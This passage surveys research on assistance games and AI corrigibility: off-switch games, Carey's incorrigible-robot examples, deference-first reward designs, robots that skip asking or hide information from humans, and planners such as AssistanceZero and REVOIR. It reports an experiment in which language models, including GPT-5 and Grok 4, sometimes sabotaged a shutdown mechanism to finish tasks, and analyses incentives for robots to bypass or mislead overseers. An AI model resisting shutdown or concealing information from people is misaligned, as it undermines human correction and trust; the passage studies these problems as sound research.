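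Russell's 99.9% figure also depends on the assumption that a nearly correct prior leads to a nearly correct outcome. This assumption needs an argument, because Skalse and Abate show that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can reverse an inferred preference. Their result doesn't show that such errors are likely, and Yudkowsky doesn't prove that every rule people can write down leads to disaster.

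*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives two reasons why a robot might not defer. The first, which is close to Yudkowsky's, is that the robot might not learn people's actual preferences. The second is that it might not value learning at all. The proof that waiting is never worse assumes that the robot maximizes expected reward and updates by Bayes' rule. Philosophers also defend other rules of choice, and an agent that follows some of these, such as ones that give extra weight to bad outcomes, can prefer to turn down free information.

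### A sign error

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs small games in which a programming mistake removes the robot's incentive to obey. "Incorrigible" here means unwilling to accept correction or shutdown, a broader sense than in the block game. The reward parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it values the risky action at 2 + 52θ, and it does not account for the possibility that its reward function is faulty.

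The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and updates its belief correctly, but nothing the human says about θ can change its choice, because by its formula the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are more than 1. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the human loses 50, which lowers her average by 2.5. Gains in the other cases raise it by at most 1.45.

Carey then tries several kinds of off switch:

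| The robot | What the human can achieve on average |
|---|---|
| Has a switch but decides for itself whether to obey | A loss, whatever she does |
| Has hard-coded obedience to the switch | 0.9 |
| Has hard-coded obedience but can avoid situations where the switch works | A loss |
| Also gets a large reward for shutting down | 0, because it always shuts down |
| Gets as much for shutting down as for continuing, and avoiding the switch costs it a little | A gain |
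| The same, but avoiding the switch pays it a little | A loss |

In the second row, she orders the safe action and presses the switch if the robot takes the risky one anyway. She earns 1 with the nine sound robots and 0 with the faulty one. The last two rows are for *utility indifference*, a proposal to compensate the robot for shutting down so that it has no preference about being switched off. Whether this works depends on a trivial side benefit, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts.

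A hard-coded switch does not solve every problem, but Carey argues for it because it depends on fewer things going right. It requires one small module to work, and engineers can check a small module thoroughly. The incentive in the off-switch game requires the whole prior and the whole reward function to be sound, and a switch is meant for cases where something like that has failed. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button."

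These games were designed to go wrong, so they don't show how often real robots would. The faulty robot also assigns zero probability to a coding error, and Russell says designers should avoid such certainty. Carey replies that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, each of which can contain an error that the robot doesn't consider.

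### Learning from stated choices

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ask whether the original result still holds when the robot has to learn the human's tastes with machine-learning methods. In their example, a woman compares risottos made with different amounts of butter. Her choices are the signal the robot uses to estimate how much she would like any recipe. The robot then proposes a new recipe, and it can cook that one, stick to her current favorite, or let her decide. Her choices contain random noise, both when she compares recipes and when she makes the final decision.

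If the human makes no errors, letting her decide whether to switch the robot off is never worse than the alternatives. If she does make errors, the robot lets her decide only if it is uncertain about the reward, and even then its choice depends on how its uncertainty compares with the noise in her choices.

The first case also changes if the robot receives a small penalty for asking, because a robot that is certain about the reward then never asks, even when the human is perfectly rational. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalize a robot for asking questions. That advice may be hard to follow in a commercial product, because users find constant requests for confirmation annoying.

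Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot saw 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, while robots that kept a full belief about them did. Which of three methods the robots used to approximate that belief made little difference. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't estimate people's utilities with models that give only point predictions, as standard neural networks do.

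The simulation result follows almost directly from the theorem, since a robot with a single estimate behaves as if it were certain. It still identifies a practical mistake that designers can avoid. Thirty comparisons leave plenty of doubt about someone's taste in risotto, and the first robot discarded that doubt. Keeping it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because his robot has tracked its uncertainty correctly and has none left. The analysis also assumes that the human and the robot share a correct prior, which Benavoli and colleagues consider unlikely in real applications. They suggest looking for priors that favor deference when the stakes are high.

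### Putting obedience first

If uncertainty doesn't reliably make a robot defer, designers could make deference a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five components, in order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The robot maximizes a weighted sum of these, with weights far enough apart that the lower components can't outweigh deference.

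Suppose task rewards lie between −2 and 2 and the weights are 11, 7, 6, 5 and 1. The first component scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off, so its weight of 11 gives waiting a 22-point lead. Truthfulness, caution and the task together can favor acting by at most 12 + 5 + 4 = 21 points. The robot therefore waits, whatever it believes about the human's preferences and however often the human errs. Nayebi proves this for a one-step off-switch game in which the two players can also see different things.

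This avoids both fully updated deference and Carey's sign error, provided the mistake is in the task reward and not in the deference component. But it requires the robot to wait even when waiting is bad for the human, so the self-driving car would wait for the toddler's approval. In the fridge example with an error rate of 40%, the human would get 0.7 from this robot and 1 from one that acts.

Nayebi also proves that accepting correction and being beneficial are logically independent. The robot is guaranteed to do no net harm only if the human is vigilant, meaning that she presses the switch whenever her evidence suggests that the action would do more harm than good. If she is careless, the robot still defers to her, unlike in the off-switch game, but it can do harm because she fails to press the switch when she should.

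The guarantee is also weaker for longer tasks. Nayebi extends it to many steps and to components that the robot has learned imperfectly, and bounds the probability that the robot acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The theorem assumes that each component's safety margin exceeds a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. Given the required order of the weights, this is possible only if γ is below 1/9, meaning that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of a reward now. Few useful robots would discount future rewards so heavily, so the proposal is plausible but unproven for ordinary planning over many steps.

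Giving an instruction to allow shutdown top priority also doesn't guarantee that a trained system will follow it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence over everything else.

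## What changes when human and robot see different things?

In the off-switch game, letting the human decide leads to better outcomes because she knows everything the robot knows and also knows what she wants. The rest of the theory so far similarly assumes that both players see the whole state of the world and that θ is the only thing the robot doesn't know. But an assistant often knows things the human doesn't, for example because it has read code or sensor data that she hasn't.

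In a *partially observable assistance game*, the human and the robot may each see things that the other misses. The game adds to the original tuple a set of possible observations for each player and a rule O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of what each of them sees after they act. The human still knows θ.

The reduction to a single-agent problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states fails when the human and robot see different things, because it relied on a coordinator from whom only θ was hidden. Suppose the woman and the robot are in different rooms, and at each step each privately sees one of two things. After ten steps there are 2¹⁰ × 2¹⁰, or about a million, combinations of private histories, and the coordinator's hidden state has to cover them all. The robot's belief about θ also no longer summarizes everything that matters. The woman has to infer what the robot has seen from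 its actions, just as the robot infers what she wants from hers. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, note that the general game is as hard as a decentralized POMDP, but becomes an ordinary POMDP again if the players share everything they privately know.

Recent work on solving assistance games has often avoided this difficulty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let both players see the whole state, and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game in which only the human has private information.

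### When the robot should not ask

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to shutdown. A state, which includes the facts and the human's tastes, is drawn at random, and each player gets a private observation of it. The robot then acts, waits for her decision or switches itself off, as before. The human is perfectly rational, asking her carries no penalty, and the two follow the best joint plan. In the original game, those conditions were enough to make waiting optimal.

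In their main example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code for the job, either legacy code that works on 1.0 or modern code that works on 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
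|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, allowing the code would earn (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she presses the switch. On version 2.0, it would earn 2 on average, so she allows it. The pair averages (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0. The pair averages (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal plan, even though the robot bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time. The robot knows that legacy code can do little harm, but she would have blocked it on 1.0 for fear of a crash.

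If the robot misreads the type of code with probability e, the pair averages (7 − 8e)/4, so the plan still beats always waiting as long as e is below three eighths. A more serious worry is that the payoffs may be incomplete. Garber and colleagues point out that payoff functions often can't express everything a person cares about, so a robot that avoids shutdown to maximize one may be doing something she would have wanted to stop.

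A general theorem applies when one player's observation is *redundant*, meaning that it adds nothing about the state to what the other player has observed. If the robot's observation is redundant, there is an optimal plan in which the robot always waits, and if the human's is redundant, there is one in which the robot never waits. Neither player needs to know the full state for this to hold. The original off-switch result follows, because in that game the robot knows nothing that the human doesn't.

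### Better information, less deference

One might expect a robot to defer more as the human learns more, or as the robot itself knows less. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen in both cases. In a variant of the file example, the woman's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is of type A or type B, and all six combinations are equally likely:

| Her system | Type A | Type B |
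|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, she blocks the code when that digit is 1, because running either type of code would lose on average. She allows it on 2.0. The robot does best to wait with both types, and the pair's average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human can see the whole version number, she still blocks the code on 1.0 but now allows it on 1.1. Both choices are right for type B but wrong for type A, where she blocks a gain of 1 on 1.0 and allows a loss of 2 on 1.1. The robot therefore does better to ask only about type B and run type A without asking, which recovers the gain of 1. The pair then averages 1.33, compared with 1.17 if the robot kept asking about both.

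In another example, the robot becomes less informed. A coding assistant can try to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of adding new ones. It knows whether there are few, some or many bugs, but only the programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert. With few, some or many bugs, the attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. The assistant asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many, because either kind of programmer would want it to. The average payoff is 1.83. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many," it does best to go ahead in both cases and ask only when there are few. It asks less often, and the average falls to 1.67.

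In both examples the better-informed pair earns more, which is consistent with the standard result that free information never hurts someone who uses it well. Garber and colleagues show that, for two players, making either player's observations more informative never lowers the payoff of the best joint plan, because the pair could always ignore the extra detail. But the theorem does not cover how often the robot waits. Extra information lets the pair tell apart situations they used to treat alike, and under the new best plan the robot may wait more often or less often.

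### What talking repairs

In the original file example, the robot could tell the woman which code it has. She would then run it only when it was compatible, and the pair would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2, more than they could earn under any plan without messages. Garber and colleagues prove that when the players can send free messages before acting, it is optimal for the robot always to wait if it can report everything it has observed, and never to wait if the human can do so instead. A designer who wants to keep the human in charge should therefore probably put more effort into what the robot can tell her than into what she can tell the robot.

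A limited channel offers no such assurance. Allowing more messages never lowers the best payoff, but it can reduce deference. Garber and colleagues construct a game with three possible robot observations. A robot that can't send messages always waits. A robot with two possible messages uses them to distinguish two rare situations in which the human's knowledge matters a great deal, and acts alone in the common one. With three messages, it can always wait again. (With the payoffs that the paper prints, always waiting does equally well in the two-message case, but a small change to one payoff breaks the tie.)

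Restricting what the human can say can also make the robot wait for her less often. In the example given, however, the robot switches itself off whenever it doesn't wait, so waiting less often doesn't always mean going ahead without her.

Nayebi's deference-first robot always waits, so none of these reversals affect it. In the file example without messages, always waiting would earn the pair 1 instead of 1.75. But the robot can also send messages, which its truthfulness component requires to be true. Its task component gives it a reason to mention the type of code. If the human understands the message, the robot can wait every time and the pair still earns the full 2.

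### When she reads nothing into the question

The best joint plans require the human to understand what it means when the robot asks. Garber and colleagues also consider a fixed model of a human who decides from her own observation alone, without inferring anything from being asked. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand tended to reason only one or two steps ahead. Both reversals still occur with this human, because in those examples she would give the same answers whether or not she made that inference.

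Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how such a human can let harm happen even when the robot shares her reward and knows about the danger. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. On average this is worth 430 to the supervisor if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken, but she knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous. Given what she knows, the plan is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let it go ahead. The robot foresees this. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and it probably topples the stack.

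If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question serves as a warning and the human stops the robot. This agreement is useful even though the robot is unsure of her preferences. In Tong's example, there is only a 50% chance that she would want to stop a hazardous grasp, but the agreement still gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 compared with never asking. Without the agreement, she would intervene only if she thought more than 34% of proposals were hazardous.

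Repeating the task can help. The supervisor may see enough toppled stacks to become suspicious. Or the robot can start asking whenever there is a hazard, accepting that she will ignore the first question. Tong assumes that she learns from that question only in time for the next round. Either way, at least one dangerous grasp goes ahead before she starts to intervene.

The warning also works only if the robot doesn't ask about everything. If it asks before every grasp, the human can't tell from its question which grasp is dangerous. This complicates the advice of Benavoli and colleagues that designers should not penalize questions. A robot that could say that the bracket is broken would avoid the problem, but Tong's interface only lets the robot ask or act.

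If the human ignores the meaning of the question, informing her can even lower the payoff. In another example from Garber and colleagues, there are three equally likely situations, and the robot sees whether the state is type A or type B. The robot's action is worth 1 in the first situation, whatever the type. In the second it is worth 2 for type A and −3 for type B, and in the third it is always worth −4. If the human can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in the first, and the pair averages 0.33. If she can't tell the first from the second, she allows it in both. The robot then waits for her decision when it sees type A and switches itself off when it sees type B. This raises the average to 0.5, so a robot that maximizes her reward would prefer her to know less.

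### Hiding things from the person it helps

Emmons and colleagues study when a robot that shares the human's reward would act on such a preference. They call an action *observation-interfering* if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives the human a strictly more informative view, meaning that she could reproduce the poorer view by blurring the richer one. They avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though she is less certain than she could have been.

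When the robot has no private information, at least one optimal joint plan involves no interference. In one example, a robot installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. She wouldn't run the experiment without a log, so the robot's best policy is to turn logging on, even though this exposes its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on RLHF, which found that training on human ratings can reward a model for hiding error messages.

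The robot has an incentive to interfere with what the human sees once it knows something she doesn't, even if both play optimally. Suppose she asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. Only the robot knows which versions are compatible with her other software, and all it can do is remove versions from the list. If three are available and one is compatible, she picks the right one a third of the time from the full list and every time from the filtered list. Each removal counts as interference, but she ends up better informed about what matters to her.

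Emmons and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox by judging whole policies. If a person knows that the robot removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the filtered list which versions work. She couldn't have learned this from the full list. They prove that every game has an optimal joint plan that doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If the robot can also send her everything it knows, there is an optimal plan in which no single action interferes either, because the robot can show the full list and say which versions work. They caution that the proof assumes messages take no time or effort and that she can understand them, whereas real messages take time to read and may confuse her.

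When the human picks whatever gives her the best immediate outcome, the robot can have a different incentive to mislead her, which is to learn her preferences. Suppose she is choosing between two computers. She cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about the brand of processor. The robot knows neither preference, and later it will have to choose a machine for her. If both computers have ordinary processors, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. By making one of them look like a graphics machine, the robot can learn which type of processor she prefers.

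In this example, the right choice is worth 1 now and 10 later. If each preference is equally likely to go either way, the disguise lowers her expected immediate payoff by 0.5, because she may end up with the wrong brand, and raises her later one by 5, because the robot no longer has to guess. Here the robot interferes even by the broader standard, since its policy as a whole leaves her knowing less about the machines.

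A perfectly strategic human could make the disguise unnecessary by using her choice as a code, taking the left machine if she prefers graphics processors and the right one if she doesn't. But she would have to agree on the code with the robot in advance and ignore which machine she wanted. Letting the robot send her messages doesn't help, because the robot lacks information that only she has. Emmons and colleagues prove that free communication in both directions removes the robot's incentive for the disguise. She can then state her preference and still choose the machine she likes, and the robot can report what it knows without hiding anything.

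That remedy requires a channel that can carry everything she privately knows, including θ, and if people could state θ in full, there would be little need for an assistance game. It is more realistic for a narrow question like the one about processors, where the robot can just ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking becomes tedious when a robot has many decisions to make. That is true, but a few extra questions seem worth asking if they keep people from being misled about what they are choosing.

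Human error creates a third incentive, even if neither player has private information. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1 has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The robot can show her a long manual, from which she would learn which setting is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she would learn only which is better. With the manual, she picks the wrong setting 27% of the time when the better one is worth 1 and almost never when it is worth 7. With the summary, the better setting has an expected value of 4 in both cases, so she errs only 2% of the time. As a result, she averages 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

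Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that long documents are easier to misread, but length plays no part in the calculation. The effect comes entirely from the Boltzmann rule, under which people become careless when they learn that little is at stake. When β is below about 0.77, the manual is better, because she makes more mistakes overall and knowing when 7 is at stake makes her more careful in that case. A communication channel can't remove the robot's incentive to withhold information, since that incentive exists because she would choose worse with the information.

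A simulation combines private information with human error. Each of five products has two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees the first quality of every product, while only the robot sees the second, and only for two products. The robot can hide any of the products before the human makes a Boltzmann choice based on the quality she sees. If she chooses almost at random, the robot should hide all but one product, which raises the average value of her choice from 1.00 to 1.21. If she always picks the best product she can see, the robot should hide only one, which raises the average from 1.333 to 1.352. The robot gains more by hiding products when it has more private information, but hiding a product also prevents the human from using what she knows about it.

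In these models, the robot hides things only for the human's benefit. Outside the models, she may be unable to tell whether a robot is hiding things for her benefit or for some other purpose, since a list that omits incompatible versions looks much like one that omits versions a vendor would rather she didn't use. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they have hidden something and let users override it.

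## Can the equilibrium be computed or learned?

A robot can play its part in an equilibrium only if someone has found that equilibrium, and the search is large even when θ is the only thing hidden from the robot. The coordinator reduction leaves a single decision-maker, which must choose at every step both an action for the robot and a rule that assigns the human an action for each possible goal. With four goals and four actions per player, the coordinator has 4⁴ × 4 = 1,024 options at every step, while the robot has only four.

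### Working out her choice inside the plan

Malik and colleagues found a way to plan without searching over every rule a coordinator might give the human. The human knows θ and sees the whole state, so once a planner has fixed how the robot will respond to each of her actions, it can calculate which action she would take.

Their planner works backward from the end of the task and builds *conditional plans* for the robot. A conditional plan σ consists of an action to take now, aᴿ, and a further plan v(aᴴ) to follow after each action aᴴ that the human might take. For each plan, the planner stores a value V for every combination of a world state s and a reward parameter θ. To extend the plans back by one step, it first works out what each of her actions would be worth to her, using the values it has already stored for later steps:

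Q(s, aᴴ; θ, σ) = Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ)·V(s′; θ, v(aᴴ))

It then assumes that she takes the best one:

V(s; θ, σ) = R(s; θ) + γ·max over aᴴ of Q(s, aᴴ; θ, σ)

The second equation is a modified *Bellman update*, the standard step in which a planner computes the value of acting now from the values of acting later. The modified update takes a maximum over the human's actions. This replaces the list of rules, so the planner chooses only among the robot's own actions. At the end, it picks the plan with the highest average value under the robot's belief about θ. Malik and colleagues prove that this plan is still optimal.

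In the soup-or-salad kitchen, the woman moves first and the robot replies with purée or toast, so the robot has four conditional plans. The table gives the value of each plan if she responds to it without errors.

| Reply to tomatoes | Reply to spinach | She wants soup | She wants salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purée | Toast | 2 | 1.62 | 1.81 |
| Toast | Toast | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Toast | Purée | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
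| Purée | Purée | 2 | 1 | 1.50 |

The planner compares four plans and finds the optimal one. A coordinator would have to pair each plan with each of the human's four possible rules, for 16 combinations.

The same update can handle a human who makes mistakes. The planner averages over her actions, weighted by how likely she is to take each one, instead of taking the maximum. Those probabilities can come from any model that derives them from the Q values, such as Boltzmann rationality. At β = 1, reasoning that starts from a literal human ends at the worse of the kitchen's two equilibria. The planner finds the better one because it compares whole plans, taking into account her response to each.

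The optimality proof covers only a human who makes no errors. With a Boltzmann-rational human, discarding a plan for later steps because another looks better may be unsafe, since she makes a mistake more often when it loses less value. Suppose she has β = 5 and chooses between actions worth 1 and 0, for an average value of 0.993. If the robot could recover half the value after the bad action, she would choose that action more often, and the average would fall to 0.962.

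Malik and colleagues timed the old and new updates on a cooking game with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds. The researchers also built the update into approximate planners and solved a game with about 10¹⁰ states. With four recipes and four ingredients, their tree search averaged 0.63, compared with 0.51 and 0.43 for its two competitors, but the reported spreads were between 0.12 and 0.22, so this gain is less clear than the speedup.

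This made small games easy to solve, but large ones remained infeasible. The planner still keeps a value for every θ, and the number of conditional plans grows very quickly with the length of the task. With four actions per player, the robot has more than four trillion three-step plans before the planner discards any.

### A house with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a game with too many possible goals to list. In their Minecraft task, the human and the assistant build a house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which holds one of ten block types (counting air). There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The players can move, place blocks and break blocks, which gives more than 20,000 actions in total, though most are impossible at any given moment. A correct placement or removal earns 1 point, and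 an incorrect one loses 1.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a fixed model of the human. The assistant built essentially nothing. They think the reward was too noisy, because it depends on the human's actions as well as the assistant's and on a house the assistant cannot see. Early in training, the assistant mostly learns that placing blocks usually loses points, so it stops placing them. When they rewarded it only for its own blocks and added an incentive to place correct ones, it built 7% of the house. They warn that an assistant rewarded this way is no longer playing an assistance game, and might stop the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

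Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman at chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move. The search needs to know what happens after a move and how much reward it brings. In an assistance game, the first depends on the human and the second on the hidden θ, so AssistanceZero's network learns to predict both. It takes in the history of play and has four outputs:

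- which actions look promising for the assistant
- how much reward to expect from here on
- what the human will do next
- how likely each block type is at each location in the finished house

If the network gives a 70% chance that a certain empty spot should hold stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. At 40%, it is worth −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait. The assistant can therefore act on its uncertainty using ten probabilities at each of 1,100 locations, rather than one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. This shortcut relies on a score that adds up block by block. It would be harder to apply to a goal whose parts have value only in combination, such as a working computer program.

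After training, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well with the search turned off, using only the network's suggested actions, so the search helped only during training. An assistant without a memory of earlier moves contributed nothing.

### Which human should it train with?

AssistanceZero needs a model of the human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people in 18 building sessions. In half of the sessions the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped. Some of the models were trained to imitate these recordings. Others were trained without them, only to earn reward, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality. The best kind combined imitation with tree search, so it behaved like the recorded people but also worked toward the goal. In the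 table, a lower prediction error means better predictions of people's actions.

| Model of the human | Prediction error | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, with tree search | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitation with tree search | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | | 25% | 95% |

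The Boltzmann model, the standard one in the theory of assistance games, was the worst at predicting people here and built three times as fast as they did. Assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models also did worst when paired with the other models. The model trained only by imitation predicted people's next actions best, but its small errors accumulated, and it often failed to finish.

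Laidlaw and colleagues then compared AssistanceZero with assistants trained by methods more like those used for language models. A "pretrained" assistant learned to predict human actions from 10,000 simulated sessions and acted only when it was confident what the human would do next, much as autocomplete does. They fine-tuned another on recordings of the human helper. All three worked with the imitation-and-search human on unfamiliar houses:

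| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Pretrained | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the expert human. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When one of them broke a block or two of a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the extra row. These results are good evidence that the method works outside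 simulation, though the task had an exact blueprint and a score for every block.

### A best response is only half of an equilibrium

AssistanceZero searches for the best response to one fixed model of the human. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) takes the same approach, and Laidlaw and colleagues credit it with showing that fixing the human model makes the assistant's problem an ordinary POMDP. AssistanceZero's simulated human can react to the blocks the assistant places, but her policy does not change as the assistant improves, so the pair may not reach equilibrium.

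The difference can reduce the pair's reward. In the kitchen, the best response to a literal human who makes no errors earns 1.655 on average, while the optimal joint plan earns 1.81. A real woman might close that gap. Once she notices that the robot purées whenever she chops tomatoes, she can start her salads with spinach, and the pair earns 1.81 without any retraining. But if the designer assumes that she ignores the robot and has β = 1, the robot's best response is to make toast whatever she does, so she has no reason to change her behavior.

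A robot trained as a best response to a fixed human model therefore relies on the person to adapt, which she can do only if its behavior gives her something to adapt to. The Minecraft study provides little evidence about this, because each participant built only one house with the assistant. The human model may include some teaching behavior, since half the recordings show people working with a helper who couldn't see the blueprint. Designers could also record people working with the finished assistant, update the human model and retrain the assistant, but alternating updates like this can still end at an inferior equilibrium.

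In return, the designer gets a problem that existing methods can solve, and can model people from data instead of assuming they play their half of an equilibrium. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a product that strangers will use without instructions. A wrong model can still cause harm, as it can for any robot that infers a reward from behavior.

### Learning the reward first

The usual alternative is to learn a reward function first and optimize it afterward. In RLHF, people compare answers, a model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that the model predicts people will prefer. According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* showed that an assistant can satisfy people's preferences better if it treats learning and optimization as one problem.

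An assistant can start with the work it already knows enough to do. A kitchen robot that had to learn the reward first would wait until it knew which dinner the woman wanted. An assistant can toast bread, which goes with both dinners, and leave the tomatoes until her next move shows which one she wants. In the Minecraft task, a good assistant digs the foundation first and watches, because digging requires very little knowledge of the house and decorating requires a lot. An assistant also has a reason to ask questions. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF usually rewards single answers, which discourages clarifying questions because a question rarely looks like a good answer.

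The combined approach is harder to carry out. RLHF needs a model of how people rate answers, whereas an assistance game needs a model of how they act throughout a task, including how they respond to the assistant. RLHF can also use ratings of answers to questions whose true θ nobody could write down, but the training program for an assistance game needs θ to compute the reward. When the learned reward is in a separate model, developers can test that model before they optimize against it. AssistanceZero's network predicts the goal explicitly, but the assistant works equally well when it takes its actions directly from the network, without a search that uses the prediction.

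Nobody has yet shown that assistance games outperform RLHF in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a full RLHF baseline because people would have had to judge single actions, such as a step to the left, which mean little in isolation. Their fine-tuned assistant corresponds only to the stage before RLHF.

### Assistants that use language

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to train a language model in an assistance game. Chat messages would be the actions, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a user who knows the description, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant that merely convinced the simulated user it had succeeded would still get a low score. For coding, θ could include tests that the user never sees, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user has overlooked.

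*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game without training. It argues that existing solvers, including those of Malik and colleagues and of Laidlaw and colleagues, can't handle goals and actions expressed in ordinary language. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model write several hypotheses about what the user wants and score how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a possible question, revises the hypotheses and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks the question only if the estimated improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

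In the kitchen, a robot that considers soup and salad equally likely can make toast for a payoff of 0.62. If it asks first, it can do the right thing for either dinner and get 0.81 on average, so asking is better if answering lowers her payoff by less than 0.19. Now suppose she can also interrupt the robot as soon as it starts on the wrong thing. If it starts to purée without asking, it is right half the time, and otherwise she sends it to make toast. The average payoff is again 0.81, minus half the loss from an interruption. Starting without asking is then better unless an interruption lowers her payoff by more than twice as much as a question does. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include such corrections in their model, and REVOIR does ask less when users can make them easily.

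On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they reasoned more, so more reasoning alone did not make them better at detecting missing information. However, the users were all language models. REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator, which makes the test somewhat harder, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a person. REVOIR also looks ahead only one exchange, and it too plans against a fixed user, so it approximates a best response.

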